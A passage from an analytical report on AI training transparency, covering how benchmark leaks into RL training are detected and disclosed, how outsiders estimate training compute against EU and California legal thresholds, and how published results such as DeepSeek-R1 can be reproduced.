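Here *p* is the probability of each possible token, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. If two tokens have a 50% chance each, the entropy is 0.69 nats. If one has 99% and the other 1%, the entropy is 0.06 nats.

The tester first has the model solve the problem, always taking its most probable token, then shows the model its solution and asks for a different one. Each solution gives a list of entropies, one per token. The tester calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when their patterns match, and multiplies it by the length of the shorter solution divided by that of the longer. If the cosine similarity is 0.9 and the solutions are 400 and 500 tokens long, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A high score suggests that the model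 repeated its earlier reasoning despite being asked for a different solution. Low entropy alone would not show that the model had trained on the problem, because RL also lowers entropy on problems the model has never seen.

To test the method, Tao and colleagues created leaks on purpose. They mixed half the problems from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 into a larger set of RL tasks, trained several models of up to 7 billion parameters, and checked whether various detectors could tell the two halves apart. They did the same with two kinds of generated logic puzzle, which let them rule out leaks from pretraining.

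The measure of success was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen leaked problem gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and detectors designed for earlier stages of training did little better. Self-Critique did better than those detectors on all four sets of problems, improving AUC by up to 30%.

This is good evidence that RL leaves a detectable trace, but the method can't yet settle a dispute about a particular model. Each AIME comparison uses only 15 leaked problems and 15 clean ones. With samples that small, random guessing would typically produce an AUC between about 0.3 and 0.7, so the results on the larger puzzle sets are stronger evidence. It is also unknown whether the trace looks the same in a model a hundred times larger, or in one trained on a rewritten version of the test problem.

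The method also needs the probability of every possible next token, so outsiders can use it mainly on open-weight models. Because no fixed score separates leaked problems from clean ones, someone testing a new model would have to compare the benchmark with fresh problems of similar difficulty.

### Anthropic's disclosures about Claude Opus 4.5

A model's written working can also reveal a leak. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 includes an AIME problem about the divisors of 2025. The model's working ended with the fraction 27,903/32,768, and the last step was to add the numerator and denominator. They sum to 60,671, but the model wrote 237, the correct answer, which doesn't follow from its working.

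Anthropic found that rewritten AIME questions, official solutions and answers from other models had stayed in the training data despite its filters. The filters removed documents that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark or shared more than 40% of their 20-grams with one. They also removed documents with canary strings, which are distinctive character sequences that some test writers add so that developers can find and exclude their tests. Anthropic staff then searched the remaining data by hand.

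The company reports 92.8% on AIME 2025 without tools and warns that contamination may have inflated the score. This warning is more useful than an assurance that the company decontaminated its data, because readers learn which score is at risk and why. The company doesn't say how many of the 30 problems were affected, so readers still can't correct the score.

The same card shows how much a short statement about training data can change how readers interpret a result. In each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, a model must work out the rule that connects a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. In the first version of the card, Anthropic charted scores on the public test puzzles and stated that it had trained the model only on the public training puzzles. Readers would naturally have taken the chart as evidence of how well the model handled new puzzles.

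Anthropic corrected the statement on 24 November 2025. It had trained the model on a reshuffled collection drawn from both the public training and public test puzzles, so a high score on the public test might partly reflect puzzles the model had practised on. The company replaced the chart with scores on a set that the benchmark's organisers, the ARC Prize Foundation, do not publish.

The best of those scores, 80.0%, needs a milder qualification because the model had not trained on the unpublished puzzles but had practised on many of the same kind, which a rival model may not have done. It scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a successor for which it had no specific training. ARC-AGI-2 is also meant to be harder, so the difference doesn't measure the benefit of practice. Outsiders could not have learned this from the scores alone.

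Anthropic also checked for answers that the model found during a test. It let the model search the web while taking Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, and flagged correct answers if the model had visited known answer sites or if its transcript contained the words "last exam". Another model flagged further cases. Staff reviewed every flagged answer and marked the confirmed cases wrong. An outsider who repeats the test without this step could get a higher score from the same model.

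### What a usable statement would contain

A statement that the developer "decontaminated the training data" doesn't allow a reader to adjust a score. A usable one would name the benchmarks it covers, explain the method, give the thresholds and the number of items removed, and report scores separately for clean and suspect problems. It would do this for pretraining data and RL tasks separately. The table shows how far the two companies' accounts of decontamination go:

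| | Microsoft AI, MAI-Thinking-1 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks covered | named for science, mathematics and competition programming; unclear for software-engineering RL tasks | the benchmarks it reports |
| Method | described for pretraining and for some RL tasks | described for the "training corpus", without separating out RL tasks |
| Thresholds | 80% for pretraining, none for RL tasks | five exact pairs, or 40% overlap |
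| Number removed | not given | not given |
| Clean and suspect scores | not given | not given, but a warning about AIME 2025 |

Even these accounts are unusually full by the standards of the companies that Wan and colleagues scored.

The number of tasks removed helps show whether a filter worked. If Microsoft AI had removed none from a collection of more than 5 million, the collection might have been clean or the filter might have been too lenient. A developer could tell the difference by planting a few hundred rewritten test problems in the data and counting how many the filter caught. Reporting that count would reveal nothing about the data's sources.

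Separate scores are the most useful item, but they need a comparison. In the example above, the model scored 95% on the suspect problems and 60% on the rest. Some of that 35-point gap might be because the suspect problems are easier. If a second model without access to the leaked material scored 75% and 60% on the same two groups, about 15 points of the gap would come from difficulty and about 20 from the leak. On a test as short as AIME, 20% is only six problems, which is too few for either gap to be reliable. For such tests, a new edition released after the developer finished collecting its data is a better check than splitting the old one.

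## Total training compute

Outsiders can estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of training text, or from the chips used and how long they ran. When a developer publishes enough for both estimates, outsiders can check one against the other. The total also matters legally, because the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and California's law on frontier models uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>.

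### Parameters and tokens

The first method is a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per active parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each active parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 operations. Training then works backwards from the error in the prediction. It calculates how the error would change if the parameter changed, and how it would change if the input changed, which the layer before needs. Each calculation takes another multiplication and addition, so the backward pass takes 4 operations, bringing the total to 6. Adjusting the parameters adds almost nothing per token, because Microsoft AI did it only once for every 134 million tokens.

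MAI-Thinking-1's base model has 34.7 billion active parameters and trained on 33.55 trillion tokens, including mid-training:

6 × 34.7 billion × 33.55 trillion ≈ 7.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

Pretraining alone accounts for 6.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. These totals are calculated from published figures. Microsoft AI gives no total in its accounts of pretraining, reinforcement learning or its computer clusters. Mistakenly using the model's 962 billion total parameters would give 1.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which is 28 times too high and above both legal thresholds.

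The formula's main omission is the work of comparing tokens in attention, which depends on the length of the text, not the number of parameters. In 65 of this model's 78 layers, each token is compared with at most 512 preceding tokens, and in the other 13 it can be compared with all of them. The published dimensions imply that these comparisons add about 8% to the arithmetic at the pretraining length of 16,384 tokens, add 27% at 65,536 and roughly double it at 262,144. Since most of the training used the shortest length, the total rises by only about 11%, to 7.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>. This assumes that each sequence is one continuous text; keeping separate documents apart would reduce the extra work. If every layer could compare each token with all preceding tokens, this work would add about 38% during pretraining.

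The formula also leaves out repeated work. Chips often run short of memory during training, so developers throw away some intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again when the backward pass needs them. Repeating the whole forward pass would raise the formula's multiplier from 6 to 8. Microsoft AI repeated part of the pass but doesn't say how much.

### Chips and time

The second method treats the run as a machine with a known speed:

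training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Trinity Large, from the American start-up Arcee AI, is a good test because figures for both methods are available. According to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*, Arcee trained the base model on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips over 33 days, which is 5.8 billion chip-seconds. The article doesn't give Arcee's peak speed or utilisation, so an outsider has to guess them. Using Microsoft AI's figures of 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second per chip and 20% utilisation, the total is 2.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

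The Decoder also reports about 13 billion active parameters and 17 trillion training tokens. The first method therefore gives 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, less than half the other estimate. The two estimates would agree if utilisation was about 9%, which is plausible because the chips were new and kept producing errors, and the 33 days may include time lost to restarts. Utilisation also varies within one company. When Microsoft AI moved to more and smaller experts and doubled the number of chips, its utilisation fell from 22% to about 16% before engineers brought it back to 20%.

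The first method is better here because it doesn't require a guess about utilisation. But it leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which could be large. Other AI models wrote more than 8 trillion of Trinity's 17 trillion tokens. Producing a token takes only the forward pass, or 2 operations per active parameter. If the models that wrote the text had 30 billion active parameters, writing it took about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, more than a third of the compute used to train Trinity.

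Outsiders can use the second method to work out how long MAI-Thinking-1's pretraining took. At 20% of peak speed, 8,192 chips perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations a day. Pretraining took 6.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, including attention, which Microsoft AI also counts in its definition of utilisation. Dividing this total by the daily rate gives 19.1 days.

Microsoft AI doesn't state the run's duration, but its reported goodput and overhead imply one. Goodput is the ideal duration of a run divided by its actual duration, so failures and slowdowns lower it. The report gives a goodput of 90.0% and 51 hours of overhead. If those 51 hours are the missing 10%, the run lasted about 510 hours, or 21 days, and the ideal duration was 459 hours, or 19.1 days.

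Such a close match is partly luck, because the company gives utilisation only as "approximately 20%". The first calculation would give 20.1 days at 19% and 18.2 days at 21%. Even so, the published figures for parameters, tokens, chips and utilisation are consistent with one another.

### Which peak speed

A chip has several peak speeds, depending on how many bits it uses for each number. Microsoft AI did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, but it measures utilisation against the chip's 16-bit peak. The 8-bit peak is twice as high. Nvidia also quotes a peak for grids in which half the numbers are zero, which doubles the speed again. An outsider who combined the 20% with the wrong peak would get a very different answer:

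| Peak speed assumed (operations a second) | Days needed for 6.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | FLOP in 459 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> (16-bit, the one Microsoft AI uses) | 19.1 | 6.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> (8-bit) | 9.6 | 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 10 × 10<sup>15</sup> (8-bit, half the numbers zero) | 4.8 | 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

The second and third rows would wrongly put pretraining compute above the European threshold. A utilisation figure is therefore of little use without the peak speed it refers to. The chip's name can also mislead, because "GB200" may mean one processor or Nvidia's module containing two.

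### The cost of reinforcement learning

In RL, the model first writes an attempt at a problem, which takes 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. Training on the attempt takes the usual 6, for a total of 8. For MAI-Thinking-1, this is about 2.8 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per token. If the 128 attempts at one problem average 20,000 tokens each, the problem takes about 7 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP.

The model also generates attempts that it never trains on. Suppose it makes 16 attempts at each of 100 problems, and 60 problems fail the first check because they are too easy or too hard. It makes 128 more attempts at each of the remaining 40, and 10 of those problems fail the second check. The model has then generated 6,720 attempts and trains on 3,840. If all the attempts are the same length, it generates 1.75 tokens for every token it trains on, and the compute per training token rises from 8 operations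 per active parameter to 9.5. The problem counts are invented, because Microsoft AI doesn't say what share of its problems failed either check. Microsoft AI also discarded attempts by versions of the model that were more than eight updates out of date.

Chip counts are a poor guide to the compute used in RL. In Microsoft AI's largest RL job, 4,096 of the 4,864 chips only generated attempts, but generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic, counting 2 operations per parameter per token for generation and 6 for training. Chips that generate text run at a small share of their peak speed because they spend much of their time reading parameters and earlier results from memory. If the other 768 chips trained at 20% utilisation, applying that figure to the whole job would overstate its compute almost fivefold.

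### Whether MAI-Thinking-1 passed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

By the simple formula, the base model took 7.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which leaves 3.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> before the European threshold. At 8 operations per active parameter per token, that is enough for about 10.9 trillion RL tokens. Microsoft AI trained on up to 7,040 sequences per step, and each could eventually hold about 131,000 tokens, so a full step would have about 920 million tokens. Reaching the threshold would take nearly 12,000 such steps.

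The answer changes if the count includes attention, which adds about half to the arithmetic for an attempt of the maximum length:

| What the count includes | Base model (FLOP) | RL tokens needed to reach 10<sup>25</sup> | Full-length steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 7.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 10.9 trillion | 11,800 |
| Attention as well | 7.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 5.4 trillion | 5,800 |
| Attention and a full repeat of each forward pass in training the base model | 10.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | none | none |

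The last row is an upper limit because Microsoft AI repeated only part of the forward pass. But it shows that how operations are counted could determine the answer even before RL begins.

Microsoft AI says that its RL runs lasted thousands of steps but doesn't give a token total. Many steps must have been well below the maximum number of tokens, because the model started with a limit of 8,000 tokens per attempt. No step could include more than 12,000 attempts. If attempts averaged 20,000 tokens, a step had at most 240 million tokens, and reaching 10.9 trillion would have taken about 45,000 steps. Reaching that total would also have kept the 768 training chips of the largest RL job busy for about 68 days at 20% utilisation, more than three times as long as pretraining. That makes 10.9 trillion tokens less likely, but the company trained three specialists in separate runs, so the total could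 be spread across them.

It is also unclear where RL for this model began. Microsoft AI sometimes replaced the base model partway through RL and trained the new one on attempts the old one had written. The finished model therefore benefited from earlier RL that its own parameters never went through, and counting that RL would raise the total. Training on a million of the saved attempts at the maximum length would add only about 0.4% of the compute used to train the base model.

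The published figures therefore don't show whether MAI-Thinking-1's training compute passed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. They make 10<sup>26</sup> very unlikely, since reaching it would take more than 300 trillion RL tokens by the simple formula.

### Epoch AI's estimates

For closed models, most outsiders rely on someone else's estimate. Epoch AI publishes a table that gives training compute for some models, along with a confidence label and a score on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The table below gives a selection:

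| Model | Released | Access | Training compute (FLOP) | Label | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | closed | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Speculative | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | closed | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | closed | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Likely | 141.8 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | closed | 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Speculative | 144.2 |
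| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | open-weight | 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Likely | 149.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | open-weight | 4.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Confident | 140.6 |

Epoch AI's labels must cover more than compute, because it labels Claude Fable 5 "Confident" but gives no compute figure for it. The labels are not error ranges, and Epoch AI doesn't explain in the table how it reached each figure.

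Estimates are scarce for recent closed models. Epoch AI leaves the compute field blank for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released in 2026. It gives figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5, which were also released in 2026 but are free to download.

Outsiders can test Epoch AI's estimate for gpt-oss-120b because OpenAI disclosed that training took 2.1 million H100-hours. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit ones. The estimate implies that the chips ran at about one-third of their 8-bit peak, or about two-thirds of their 16-bit peak. If OpenAI achieved only 20% of the 16-bit peak, as Microsoft AI did, the total would be 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than a third of the estimate.

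The first method also suggests that 4.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is too high. A model with 5.1 billion active parameters would have to train on about 160 trillion tokens to use that much compute, nearly five times as many as MAI-Thinking-1's base model used. The estimate may be too high because many of the chip-hours were used to generate RL attempts at low utilisation. Even a figure labelled "Confident" may therefore be wrong by a factor of several.

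An error matters more when the estimate is close to a threshold. The estimate for Grok 4 would have to be five times too high for the model to fall below 10<sup>26</sup>. GPT-5 would be above 10<sup>26</sup> if its estimate was too low by a factor of 1.5, which is a small error for a speculative figure. The estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro is only 3% below 10<sup>25</sup>, too close to tell which side the model is on.

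### The chips behind GPT-6 Astra

The second method uses OpenAI's figure of more than 100,000 chips for GPT-6 Astra as one of its inputs. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI also called the run its largest so far. The main text of OpenAI's launch post doesn't mention the number, but two executives have given similar figures. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as calling it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Huang, who runs Nvidia, said the hardware was from the Grace Blackwell generation.

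The same article describes the 100,000 units as server racks, but its headline and Brockman both refer to GPUs. A rack of this type holds 72 GPUs, so 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million, and using that figure would make the compute estimate 72 times too high.

These statements don't include how long the run lasted, what utilisation it achieved or how OpenAI divided the chips between pretraining and RL. The table shows the total for 100,000 chips with the same 16-bit peak as Microsoft AI's:

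| Utilisation | 30 days | 60 days | 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 20% | 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 5.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 40% | 2.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 5.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.0 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

The highest figure in the table is 16 times the lowest, but even at 10% utilisation the chips would pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in under five days, so Astra almost certainly exceeds the European threshold. It probably exceeds 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP too, though it might not if the run was short or most of the chips were used to generate RL attempts. There is no firm upper limit, because the chip count is given only as "more than 100,000" and the duration is unknown.

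OpenAI's description of the run as its largest doesn't narrow the range much, since it may refer to the number of chips rather than total compute. Axios also reports that other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, and it is unclear whether the chip count includes the hardware those models ran on.

Even an exact compute total would not reveal how many parameters Astra has. The first formula multiplies active parameters by tokens, and many pairs of numbers have the same product. MAI-Thinking-1's base model trained on nearly 1,000 tokens per active parameter because Microsoft AI wanted a compact model that would be cheap to run. The company used 100 to 200 in most of its design experiments. At 150 tokens per active parameter, the same compute would have trained a model with about 88 billion active parameters on 13 trillion tokens.

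### Compute for research

Both methods estimate the compute used in the run that produced the released model. Developers also use compute for experiments, failed runs and earlier versions, which together can easily take more than the final run.

Microsoft AI describes three large models, each with 23 billion active parameters, that it trained before MAI-Thinking-1. It trained two of them on about 20 trillion tokens each to compare code-heavy and science-heavy data, and the third, an earlier-generation model, on 30 trillion. If these were separate runs, they took about 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP together, nearly 40% more than the final base model.

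The compute used for the several thousand small models that the company trained while choosing its data mixture is harder to estimate. These models had between 760 million and 4 billion active parameters. At 100 tokens per active parameter, the smallest would take 3.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP and the largest 9.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. Three thousand models would take about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP if all were the smallest size and 2.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP if all were the largest. Research therefore probably took more compute than the final run, and may have taken several times as much.

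The difference between these totals matters to outsiders who want to know whether they could afford to repeat a run. With Microsoft AI's finished recipe, they would need only the compute for the final run, but rediscovering the recipe would also take much of the remaining compute.

Published costs can cover more than the training run. The Decoder reports that Trinity Large cost roughly $20 million, or about $12 for each chip-hour of the 33-day run. If Arcee paid $4 per chip-hour, for example, the run cost only $6.5 million and the other $13.5 million went on something else. Converting the whole $20 million into compute at that rate would then triple the estimate of the compute used in the run.

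### Compute as a guide to capability

A common objection to compute thresholds is that compute predicts capability poorly, and Epoch AI's table offers some support for this. Grok 4 has nearly eight times the estimated compute of GPT-5 but a slightly lower index score. This is weak evidence, because both compute estimates are speculative and the error ranges of the two scores overlap. DeepSeek V4 Pro is stronger evidence. It almost matches GPT-5's score with about a seventh of the estimated compute, although it came out eight months later, and GPT-5's estimate would have to be about seven times too high to close that gap.

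The usual reply is that compute predicts performance well when the design and data stay the same. Microsoft AI relies on this when it tests new designs. It trains one design at several sizes and fits a curve to the results:

loss = *A* × *C*<sup>−α</sup> + *E*

Here *C* is the training compute, *E* is the loss that would remain no matter how large *C* became, and *A* and α describe how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as *C* grows. If α were 0.05 (an invented value), ten times as much compute would remove about 11% of the loss above *E*.

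The company then uses the curve to measure what it calls efficiency gain. A gain of 1.3 means the old design would need 30% more compute to reach the new design's loss. The gain reached 1.69 between the first version that Microsoft AI trained on GB200 chips and the final one. The same amount of compute therefore produces more capability in a later model, even within one company.

Microsoft AI also tested its own and other developers' base models on private scientific text, which allows a rough comparison across companies. The table combines its results with compute estimates. The two estimates for Microsoft AI's models come from the first formula and cover pretraining only. The rest are from Epoch AI.

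| Base model | Training compute (FLOP) | Bits per byte (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.415 |
| Microsoft AI's earlier 23-billion model | 4.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.413 |
| Kimi K2 | 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> (for Kimi K2 Thinking, a later version) | 0.404 |
| MAI-Thinking-1's base model | 6.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.398 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.394 |

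The two models with the most compute predict the text best, which supports the reply. But the first three models used almost the same compute, and the gap between the best and worst of them is about as large as the gap between Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro used more than twice as much compute as Kimi K2, so differences in design and data mattered about as much here as a doubling of compute. This evidence is suggestive at best because it comes from only five models and one company's private test.

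Training compute is reasonable for sorting models into broad classes of scale, but poor for ranking two models in the same class. It also becomes a less reliable proxy for capability as methods improve, because a fixed threshold will miss models that reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used well over 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scores almost the same, used just under 10<sup>25</sup>.

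## Reproducing a published result

People use "reproduce" for at least three different jobs, and each one needs different facts.

| Job | Facts needed | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning a test on the same model | exact model version, test questions, prompts, tools, effort and sampling settings, number of attempts, scoring rule | the reported score is right |
| Repeating the training recipe at small scale | a starting model, RL tasks and their checks, the algorithm and its settings, the order of the stages | the method works outside the company |
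| Rebuilding the model | all of the above, plus the tokenizer, architecture, pretraining data, filters, training schedule, code and enough compute | the published account is complete |

### Rerunning a test

Reproducing a published result requires no facts about training, but it still often fails. A developer can replace the model behind a product name without changing the name, so a score is only meaningful for a dated version. Once the developer retires that version, outside researchers can no longer test it. Many reasoning models also have an effort setting, which controls how long they work before answering. If a report omits the setting, its score could have come from any of them.

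*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its first reasoning models, claims that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1-1217. But DeepSeek's staff had difficulty reaching OpenAI's interface from mainland China, so they copied OpenAI's published scores instead of running the tests to reproduce them. In the main results table, 10 of the 21 entries for o1-1217 are blank.

On AIME 2024, R1 scored 79.8% and o1-1217 scored 79.2%, a gap of less than a fifth of one problem. DeepSeek averaged R1's score over 64 attempts at each problem, which still leaves a typical chance error of up to 0.9 points. With one attempt per problem, it could be up to 7 points.

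The scoring rule can even change which model scores higher. DeepSeek also trained R1-Zero, an earlier model that learned to reason through RL alone, and compared it with an older version of o1. On single attempts at AIME 2024, o1 led 74.4% to 71.0%. When scoring used each model's most common answer from 64 attempts, R1-Zero led 86.7% to 83.3%.

Prompts and sampling settings also affect scores. DeepSeek warns that putting worked examples in the prompt may lower R1's score, although the standard prompts for some benchmarks include them. It also found that always choosing the most probable next token, which might seem natural for a repeatable test, made long answers more repetitive and scores less stable.

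Anyone can download R1's parameters, but they aren't enough to reproduce every published result exactly. DeepSeek used a closed OpenAI model, GPT-4-Turbo-1106, to judge R1's answers on two benchmarks of open-ended writing, so repeating those tests exactly requires OpenAI to keep offering that model.

Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail about their evaluations for outsiders to repeat them. DeepSeek at least published its sampling settings, and later its prompts.

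### Repeating the DeepSeek-R1 recipe

R1 is the best test of whether a published result can be reproduced, because DeepSeek explained its method unusually well and many groups tried to copy it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls DeepSeek's account the clearest documentation of how to turn a base model into a reasoning model.

The January 2025 paper gave the RL algorithm, called GRPO, which scores each attempt at a problem relative to the others:

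advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing about which answers are better.

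The paper also described the order of the stages. DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning, then used RL on problems with checkable answers. It used the resulting model to write new examples, retrained the base model on about 800,000 examples in total, and finished with RL that also covered helpfulness and safety.

This was enough to understand the method but not to repeat it. Three months later, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) still listed the data for the first RL stage and the exact make-up of the first examples as unknown.

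A peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), appeared in Nature in September 2025 with long supplementary notes. DeepSeek later added the same kind of detail to its original paper:

| | January 2025 | Added later |
|---|---|---|
| RL tasks | general subjects | 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in code, 22,000 in science, 15,000 in logic, 66,000 general |
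| RL settings | the formula | for a 32-billion-parameter run: 32 problems per step, 16 attempts each, learning rate 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| Later examples | about 800,000 | number and average length for each subject |
| Decontamination | no account | removal of text sharing any 10-gram with a test problem or solution |
| Compute | no account | 147,000 chip-hours on H800s, or $294,000 at $2 an hour |

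Anyone trying to reproduce DeepSeek's result would have to guess about the data. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the paper's reviewers, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", which is fair for the algorithm. For the data, DeepSeek's table lists 17,000 code tasks, including bug fixes, while its text describes 17,000 competition problems and another 8,000 bug fixes. DeepSeek puts the first set of reasoning examples in the "thousands", but the textbook gives more than 100,000. Both could be true if DeepSeek kept many solutions to each of a few thousand problems.

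The cost figure also excludes the roughly $6 million DeepSeek had already spent on the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Even the RL was too large for most laboratories. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 chips, so a group with eight such chips would have needed about 17 months.

### What the replications achieved

Open replications therefore used smaller models and supplied their own data and code. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes three of them. Open-R1, from Hugging Face, planned to repeat the whole recipe by training a model on R1's written solutions, repeating R1-Zero's RL, and then combining the two. Its team published its code and datasets, including OpenR1-Math-220k. SimpleRL-Reason, from the Hong Kong University of Science and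 Technology, and TinyZero, from UC Berkeley, tried R1-Zero's method on small models.

The same paper describes Open-R1's results as competitive with R1's but gives no scores. It also matters which step produced those results, because distillation (training one model on another's output) can succeed even if nobody has managed to repeat the RL that produced the first model's ability.

DeepSeek's own experiments show how different the two can be. The company tried both methods on Qwen2.5-32B, which has about a twentieth of R1's total parameters:

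| Model and method | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: RL on DeepSeek's own base model | 71.0% | 73.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B: RL for more than 10,000 steps | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B: distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

The second row is the most useful comparison for a replicator. Even with its own tasks, code and experience, DeepSeek got the smaller model to only 47.0% on AIME with RL. An outside group that reached 47% with a similar model would have matched DeepSeek, though it might think it had failed if it compared its result with R1-Zero's. A group that reached 72% through distillation would have confirmed that R1's solutions are good training data, but it would have learned little about whether the RL recipe works.

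A failed replication is hard to interpret because one unreported setting can decide the outcome. DeepSeek compared GRPO with an older algorithm, PPO, on mathematics problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when one of its settings was 0.95, the default in most open-source software, but nearly as well when the setting was 1.0. A group that used the default could easily have attributed the gap to the algorithm rather than the setting.

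The replications did make the method available to people outside DeepSeek. By May 2025 there were enough of them for a survey, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), to compare their data, algorithms and rewards. It concludes that the best design for the algorithm and the rewards was still an open question. That is reasonable, because when groups use different data, starting models and settings, it is hard to tell which difference caused a better score.

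### Rebuilding a fully open model

To reproduce a published result, an outsider needs a fully open release. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 is one, with published data, code and checkpoints. Another is K2-V2 (unrelated to Kimi K2), a 70-billion-parameter model from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Its report, *K2-V2* (2025), comes with the parameters, the complete training data and a record of the training run.

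The K2 team lists what went into the 12.25 trillion pretraining tokens, including:

- about 3.5 trillion words of English web text, from 99 Common Crawl snapshots
- about 950 billion words of questions and answers that a small Mistral model wrote from existing documents
- about 107 billion words of academic papers
- about 344 billion tokens of mathematics

It mostly counts words so that the figures don't depend on the tokenizer.

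The report also records decisions that a shorter account would probably omit. The learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the parameters, was supposed to fall gradually to zero. The model almost stopped improving when the rate dropped below 1% of its peak, so the team held it at that level for the rest of pretraining. The team also calculated that it should use 1,136 sequences per step, but used 1,200 to suit the number of chips. Anyone who followed only the original plan would have trained a slightly different model.

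No outside team seems to have published a full-size rebuild of Olmo 3 or K2-V2. Cost is an obvious reason. By the simple formula, pretraining K2-V2 took about 5.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, nearly three-quarters as much as MAI-Thinking-1's base model. That is about 2.9 million chip-hours on chips like Microsoft AI's at 20% utilisation, or $11 million at $4 an hour. A successful rebuild would also only produce a model that anyone can already download. The claim that these releases contain everything needed to rebuild the models is plausible but untested.

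Outsiders can use a fully open release without rebuilding the whole model. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether mathematics in mid-training makes later RL more effective could take the checkpoint from just before mid-training, repeat that stage with and without the mathematics, and run the same RL on both models. For a 32-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens, each mid-training run would take about 11,000 chip-hours and cost about $43,000 at the same price. Ordinary open-weight releases usually don't include the checkpoint or the data needed for this experiment.

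### MAI-Thinking-1 as a recipe

Microsoft AI's report is detailed enough to be tempting as a recipe. Customers with access to the preview can try the first job, provided Microsoft keeps the same version available. The other two depend on what the company published about training:

| Part of the recipe | What an outsider can copy | What an outsider must guess |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and tokenizer | nearly everything | little |
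| Pretraining data | shares, token counts and an account of the processing | the documents, including the licensed ones |
| Filters | the 80% threshold for pretraining | thresholds for the lexical and embedding filters on RL tasks |
| RL tasks | kinds, approximate numbers and difficulty limits | the tasks themselves |
| Tests used to choose the design | subjects and method | the private test texts |

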